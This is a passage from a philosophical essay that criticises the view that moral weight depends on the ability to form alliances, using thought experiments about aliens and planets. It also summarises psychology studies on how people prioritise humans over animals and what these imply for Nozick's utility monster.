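The commenter gives a different explanation, in which moral weight depends on the ability to cooperate. He thinks that members of a group, or of an alliance between groups, give each other moral weight because doing so makes the alliance work. He would welcome an alliance with reasonable aliens and give their interests weight. In his view, a species that demands humanity's extinction has ended any possible alliance, so its members' weight falls to zero, and 10^33 times zero is still zero. A related post, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, treats moral weight as a strategy that evolved social animals use to cooperate, and calls extending it to AI systems built by people a category error.

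On this view, beings who can't be allies have only "loaned" weight. A father who loves his child may be kind to the child's goldfish, but he loses that reason for kindness if the child comes to prefer cats. Animals likewise matter as long as enough humans care about them. The commenter's example of a species with no weight is the guinea worm, a parasite that can live in humans for months and causes excruciating pain. People are trying to wipe it out, and he has never heard anyone object.

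The guinea worm and the swarm are both attackers, though, so self-defence explains why people may resist them without any theory about alliances. The alliance view makes a difference only when the others are harmless. Suppose the inhabitants of five of the ten planets have powerful weapons and valuable technology, and the inhabitants of the other five have neither. Everyone is equally intelligent and has an equally good life. The alliance view gives humans a strong reason to respect the first group and much less reason to respect the second, who can't retaliate and have nothing to offer. But most people think being defenceless is a reason for more protection.

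A defender can reply that humans are a social species and dislike seeing anyone abuse the weak, so the weak will receive plenty of loaned weight. Humans who exterminated harmless neighbours would also look like bad allies to everyone else. If these replies are right, the weak would probably be protected, but their protection would still depend on the sympathies and interests of the strong. Another participant in the debate rejected this dependence. He cares about any sentient being for its own sake, and said he would stop only if his values changed, not if the being were no longer useful.

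The alliance view also gives humans no grounds for complaint when they are the weaker side. The swarm doesn't need human help and has nothing to fear from human weapons, so by the commenter's reasoning it could give humanity a weight of zero, as he does the swarm.

The planets case raises another problem for the view. The inhabitants would make good allies until the disaster strikes, and they do nothing to end the alliance afterwards. It becomes impossible only because humans need them dead. If that reduces their weight to zero, an alliance protects its members only while nobody has much to gain by betraying them.

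### Experiments on humans and animals

Psychologists have tested whether people hold Nozick's "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". In a 2021 paper that takes its title from the slogan, Lucius Caviola, Guy Kahane and colleagues reported ten studies with 4,662 participants. The studies used dilemmas in which someone can harm a few individuals to save more of the same kind. Participants found this more acceptable when the individuals were animals than when they were human.

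Participants' belief that animals suffer less and have simpler minds explained part of the difference. But the difference remained when the researchers described the animals as having greater mental capacities and a greater capacity for suffering than some of the humans. Participants were most reluctant to sacrifice humans, followed by dogs, chimpanzees and pigs, and least reluctant to sacrifice inanimate objects. This ranking is more gradual than Nozick's slogan, which has one rule for people and another for everything else. It also doesn't follow intelligence, since dogs ranked above chimpanzees.

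In *Humans First* (2022), Caviola, Kahane and two colleagues asked why people put humans ahead of animals. Across six studies with 2,217 participants, most people prioritised humans even when the animals had equal or more advanced minds. Mental capacity mattered somewhat to participants, but more for animals than for humans.

The same paper is relevant to the symmetry test. Many participants judged that all individuals should put their own species first, which is close to what Williams would expect. Others seemed to think humans are worth more in an absolute sense. The two groups would agree about saving a human before a chimpanzee, but they should disagree about whether an alien may save another alien before a human.

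Children seem to favour humans less than adults do. In two studies with 622 participants, Matti Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Paul Bloom asked adults and children aged five to nine whom to save in dilemmas with different numbers of humans, dogs and pigs. Almost all the adults would save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and most would save ten pigs over one human. The researchers concluded that people probably learn to put humans so far ahead. But people also learn that slavery is wrong, so learning a belief late doesn't show that it is mistaken.

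These findings give some reason to be careful with intuitions about the utility monster. Nozick expects readers to be appalled when everyone is sacrificed to it, and readers usually imagine human victims and a monster that isn't human. If species membership affects judgements even when the animals have greater mental capacities, some of the horror may come from the victims being human. A better test would include a second case with a human monster and alien victims, keeping the gains and losses the same. If people objected much less to that version, the example would be weaker evidence against utilitarianism than it appears.

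The experiments on sacrifice don't test this directly, because participants judge whether to harm a few to save many. In Nozick's case, many lose so that one monster can gain. People who allow a researcher to kill one pig to save several might still refuse to sacrifice a million pigs to a single blissful one. Their objection would be to the monster itself, since none of the victims would be human.
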